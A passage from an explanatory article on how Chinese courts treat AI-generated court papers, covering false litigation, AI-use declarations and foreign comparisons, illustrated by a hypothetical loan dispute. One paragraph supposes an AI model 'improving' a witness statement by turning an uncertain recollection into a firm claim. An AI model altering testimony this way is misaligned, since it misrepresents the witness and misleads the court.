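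The list isn't exhaustive. Using one of these methods is not enough by itself, since every useful prompt is targeted in some sense, and a chat app may remove a hidden label when it compresses a picture. The court must also find that the party used the method to invent facts for a lawsuit. If it does, it must dismiss the claim and can impose a fine or detention, depending on how serious the conduct was.

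A person commits the crime of false litigation by suing on invented facts and thereby disrupting judicial order or seriously harming someone else's rights. Under a 2018 interpretation by the SPC and the national prosecutors' office, conduct reaches that level if, for example, an invented claim leads a court to freeze property, hold a hearing that disrupts its normal work, or issue a judgment. Suing on invented facts several times can also be enough, as can doing it again after an earlier penalty.

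The heavier range of three to seven years applies, for example, if the offender unlawfully obtains at least 100,000 yuan. First offenders in less serious cases may avoid prosecution or punishment if, during the civil case, they admit what they did, accept the court's decision and return what they gained. If the offender also used the lawsuit to take someone's property, the prosecutor can charge fraud, and the court applies whichever provision carries the heavier penalty.

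The crime mainly covers invented legal relationships and disputes. A lender who forges a document to inflate a real debt from 30,000 yuan to 50,000 generally does not commit it, although Article 114 still applies. Forging a company's seal on the document is a separate crime.

Article 20 extends beyond court proceedings to other crimes committed with AI. 人民法院报 lists fraud, insult, defamation and offences against personal information. But under the Opinions, judges should also be cautious about innovative conduct in AI research and use, according to the newspaper's account of the drafting. An unusual use of AI therefore isn't a crime merely because it causes trouble in court.

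Courts have so far been lenient. In the Hubei rental case with the watermarked photographs, the Dawu county court only admonished the claimant's side, according to 川观新闻's *原告在庭审中出示证据，右下角却显示AI生成？* (2026). The Xiling lawyer received the same sanction for failing to check legal materials, though forging evidence is worse. Both cases predate the 2026 Opinions, which restate judges' power to fine or detain forgers.

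### Three filers in the loan dispute

If Ms Lin's lawyer cites three precedents from a chatbot without checking them, and two don't exist, the judge should disregard those two and decide the claim on the evidence and the real law. If the bank record and messages prove the loan, Ms Lin should still win, because her lawyer's carelessness doesn't change what happened between her and Mr Wu. The lawyer can expect criticism or an admonition even if she declared that she had used AI, because a declaration helps the judge see what to examine but doesn't replace checking the precedents.

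Mr Wu writes his defence with a chatbot, deletes the line that marks it as AI-generated and files it without a declaration. Every fact and citation in it is correct. He has broken the duty to declare and perhaps the labelling rules, but he hasn't forged evidence or invented a lawsuit.

The judge shouldn't reject a correct defence for this reason. There is also no obvious basis for a fine, because the Civil Procedure Law has no penalty for failing to mention AI, and a policy document can't create one. The judge could still tell Mr Wu to make the declaration, and could check his papers more closely from then on.

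Mr Wu's position gets worse if the judge asks whether he used AI and he denies it. The SPC's 2019 provisions on civil evidence allow a court to punish a party who deliberately makes false statements about the facts of the case and obstructs the trial. A lie about who drafted the defence may not concern the facts of the case, so a fine would still be doubtful. But the judge would also have good reason to distrust his account of the 50,000 yuan.

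Suppose Ms Lin never lent Mr Wu any money, but uses AI to forge a loan contract with his signature and sues him for 50,000 yuan. If the court discovers the forgery, it must dismiss the claim, and it can fine her up to 100,000 yuan and detain her for up to 15 days. She may also face up to three years in prison for false litigation if the case has reached a hearing and disrupted the court's work, or if the court has frozen Mr Wu's account.

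If she did lend him the money and forged a contract because she had lost the original, the court should reject the contract and can punish her under Article 114. It would still have to consider whether the rest of her evidence proves the loan. She probably hasn't committed the crime of false litigation, because the debt is real, but the forgery gives the judge a strong reason to doubt everything else she submits.

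### Telling error from intent

Intent distinguishes a forger from a careless lawyer, and courts usually have to infer it. Even extreme carelessness cannot amount to the crime of false litigation, because that crime requires intent.

The type of mistake can suggest whether the false material was deliberate. One of the Xiling lawyer's case numbers led to a criminal judgment that had nothing to do with medicine. This looks like a hallucination, because someone who wanted to deceive the judge would hardly choose a number that was so easy to check. The altered judicial interpretation is more suspicious because, although a model can misquote a rule, a person can also change a few words to make the rule fit the case.

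The chat history may settle whether false material in a filing was an honest mistake. If it shows that the model produced the false wording, the lawyer probably copied it without checking. If the model quoted the interpretation correctly and the filing contains different words, someone changed it afterwards. The prompts can also show whether a user asked for real cases or convincing fake ones. A litigant who wants to prove an honest mistake therefore has good reason to keep the full conversation in the account. A screenshot is weaker evidence because it may leave out earlier messages.

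The judge can also consider what the person did after the filing. A lawyer who withdraws a citation to an invented case as soon as the other side questions it is more believable than one who insists the case exists. A lawyer who cites invented cases again a month after an admonition can't plausibly claim not to know the risk, although the repeat could still be due to gross carelessness.

False evidence of facts is harder to excuse than an invented precedent. Someone can ask a chatbot an honest legal question and get a precedent that doesn't exist, but generating a new loan contract with Mr Wu's signature and presenting it as an old one is hard to explain as an honest mistake.

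### How much AI help triggers the declaration

As Si describes them, the duties apply to papers "generated" with AI, while the declaration must explain how AI "assisted". The duties clearly cover a pleading that a chatbot wrote from start to finish, but it is less clear what a lawyer should do if a chatbot only suggested the outline or shortened two paragraphs of her draft.

The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, a 2026 consultation paper from an official advisory body in England and Wales, sensibly separates tools that generate substantive content from "administrative uses" such as correcting spelling, transcribing speech and formatting. Under that approach, Mr Wu's lawyer wouldn't have to mention a grammar checker. The council's working group disagreed about legal research software, whose results can end up in an argument even if the lawyer writes every word.

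To decide whether a court paper needs an AI declaration, Chinese courts could ask whether AI supplied a fact, argument, citation or passage of text. Under this test, a lawyer would have to declare a chatbot's outline if it contained the main arguments, but not a corrected comma. Until the Supreme People's Court explains the rule, a lawyer who is unsure should declare the use of AI, since a declaration takes only one sentence.

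The best objection to such declarations is that they may soon give judges almost no information. The council expects that it will become hard to say when and how a lawyer has used AI, because ordinary legal software increasingly includes it. It also worries that declarations will raise further questions and delay cases. If 95 of every 100 pleadings carry the same sentence, a judge can't use it to decide which ones to check. A declaration that identifies the AI-written passages and the checks made would remain useful for longer than one that states only that the lawyer used AI.

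### The English proposals

The Civil Justice Council would require a declaration about AI use mostly in documents that the Chinese rule may not cover. It proposes no new rule for pleadings and written arguments, as long as each document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. For witness statements prepared for trial, the lawyer would have to declare that AI had not generated the content or altered, strengthened, diluted or rephrased the witness's evidence. Experts would have to identify the AI tools they used and explain how they used them, except for administrative tasks.

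The reason is that a judge can check a legal argument against the law but can't look up what a witness remembers. Suppose the friend who saw Ms Lin hand over cash tells her lawyer, "I think he said June." An AI model asked to improve the statement might change this to "He promised to repay her in June," which is clearer but isn't what the witness said. Expert reports raise a similar concern. The council cites a survey of 525 expert witnesses in which 20 percent had used AI in that role.

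| | Pleadings and legal arguments | Witness and expert evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 Opinions | Declare AI help and check the law cited | Check the evidence; the duty to declare AI is uncertain |
| Xiamen guidelines | Declare AI use that may affect the result | Declare AI use in detail, including prompts |
| English proposals | No declaration if a named lawyer takes responsibility | Declare that AI did not write trial witness statements; experts explain their use |
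| New South Wales | Confirm in written arguments that citations exist and are accurate and relevant | State that AI did not generate a witness statement |

England can do without a declaration on legal arguments partly because its courts already have strong powers over lawyers. The council lists public criticism, orders for lawyers to pay costs wasted by their conduct, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and referral to the police. A court may also strike out a case. A Chinese judge who finds an invented precedent has fewer clear options, so a declaration that warns her early is more useful.

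Other countries are divided on whether to require disclosure of AI use in court papers. Singapore's courts don't require a statement in advance but may ask whether a litigant followed their guidance. The federal trial court for northern Texas requires lawyers to disclose the use of generative AI on the first page of a brief. Canada's Federal Court has required disclosure of AI-generated content since May 2024, while courts in Alberta, Quebec and some other provinces only urge caution, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*.

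The English proposals are not yet rules. The council put them out for consultation and said a final report would follow. Its proposal to protect a witness's own words would still be a useful addition in China, where a litigant must check evidence for accuracy but may not have to tell the judge that AI rewrote it.

### People without lawyers

The English proposals depend on a named professional taking responsibility, so they don't help with people who have no lawyer. The council left such litigants out of its review. It noted that requiring a declaration from them could alert the court to possible errors. But they might ignore the requirement, it said, and discouraging them from using AI could make it harder for them to use the courts. Under October 2025 guidance for English judges, a judge who suspects that someone without a lawyer has used a chatbot can ask what checks they made and explain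 that they are responsible for the document.

In China the duties apply to everyone, and Mr Wu could comply with most of them. He can read statutes in a free official database and search the People's Court Case Database. Ordinary judgments are harder to check, because courts now publish fewer of them than they did around 2020. A case he can't find online may be invented or merely unpublished. He also needs some legal knowledge to notice when a real case doesn't support his argument.

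Courts could make this easier by using their online filing portals, which already check uploads for missing documents, to ask whether the person used AI and to link to the official databases. At the hearing, the judge could name any law or case she couldn't find and give Mr Wu a few days to supply the source or withdraw the citation. If he withdraws it, explaining the rule should normally be enough. If he then files another invented case, an admonition would be fair.

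Mr Wu can also avoid much of the risk by leaving precedents out. Chinese judges must know the law themselves, and past cases rarely bind them. He can use a chatbot to organise his account, then check every date and sum against his own records and declare that he did so. The judge mainly needs to know when Mr Wu repaid the 50,000 yuan and what evidence he has.
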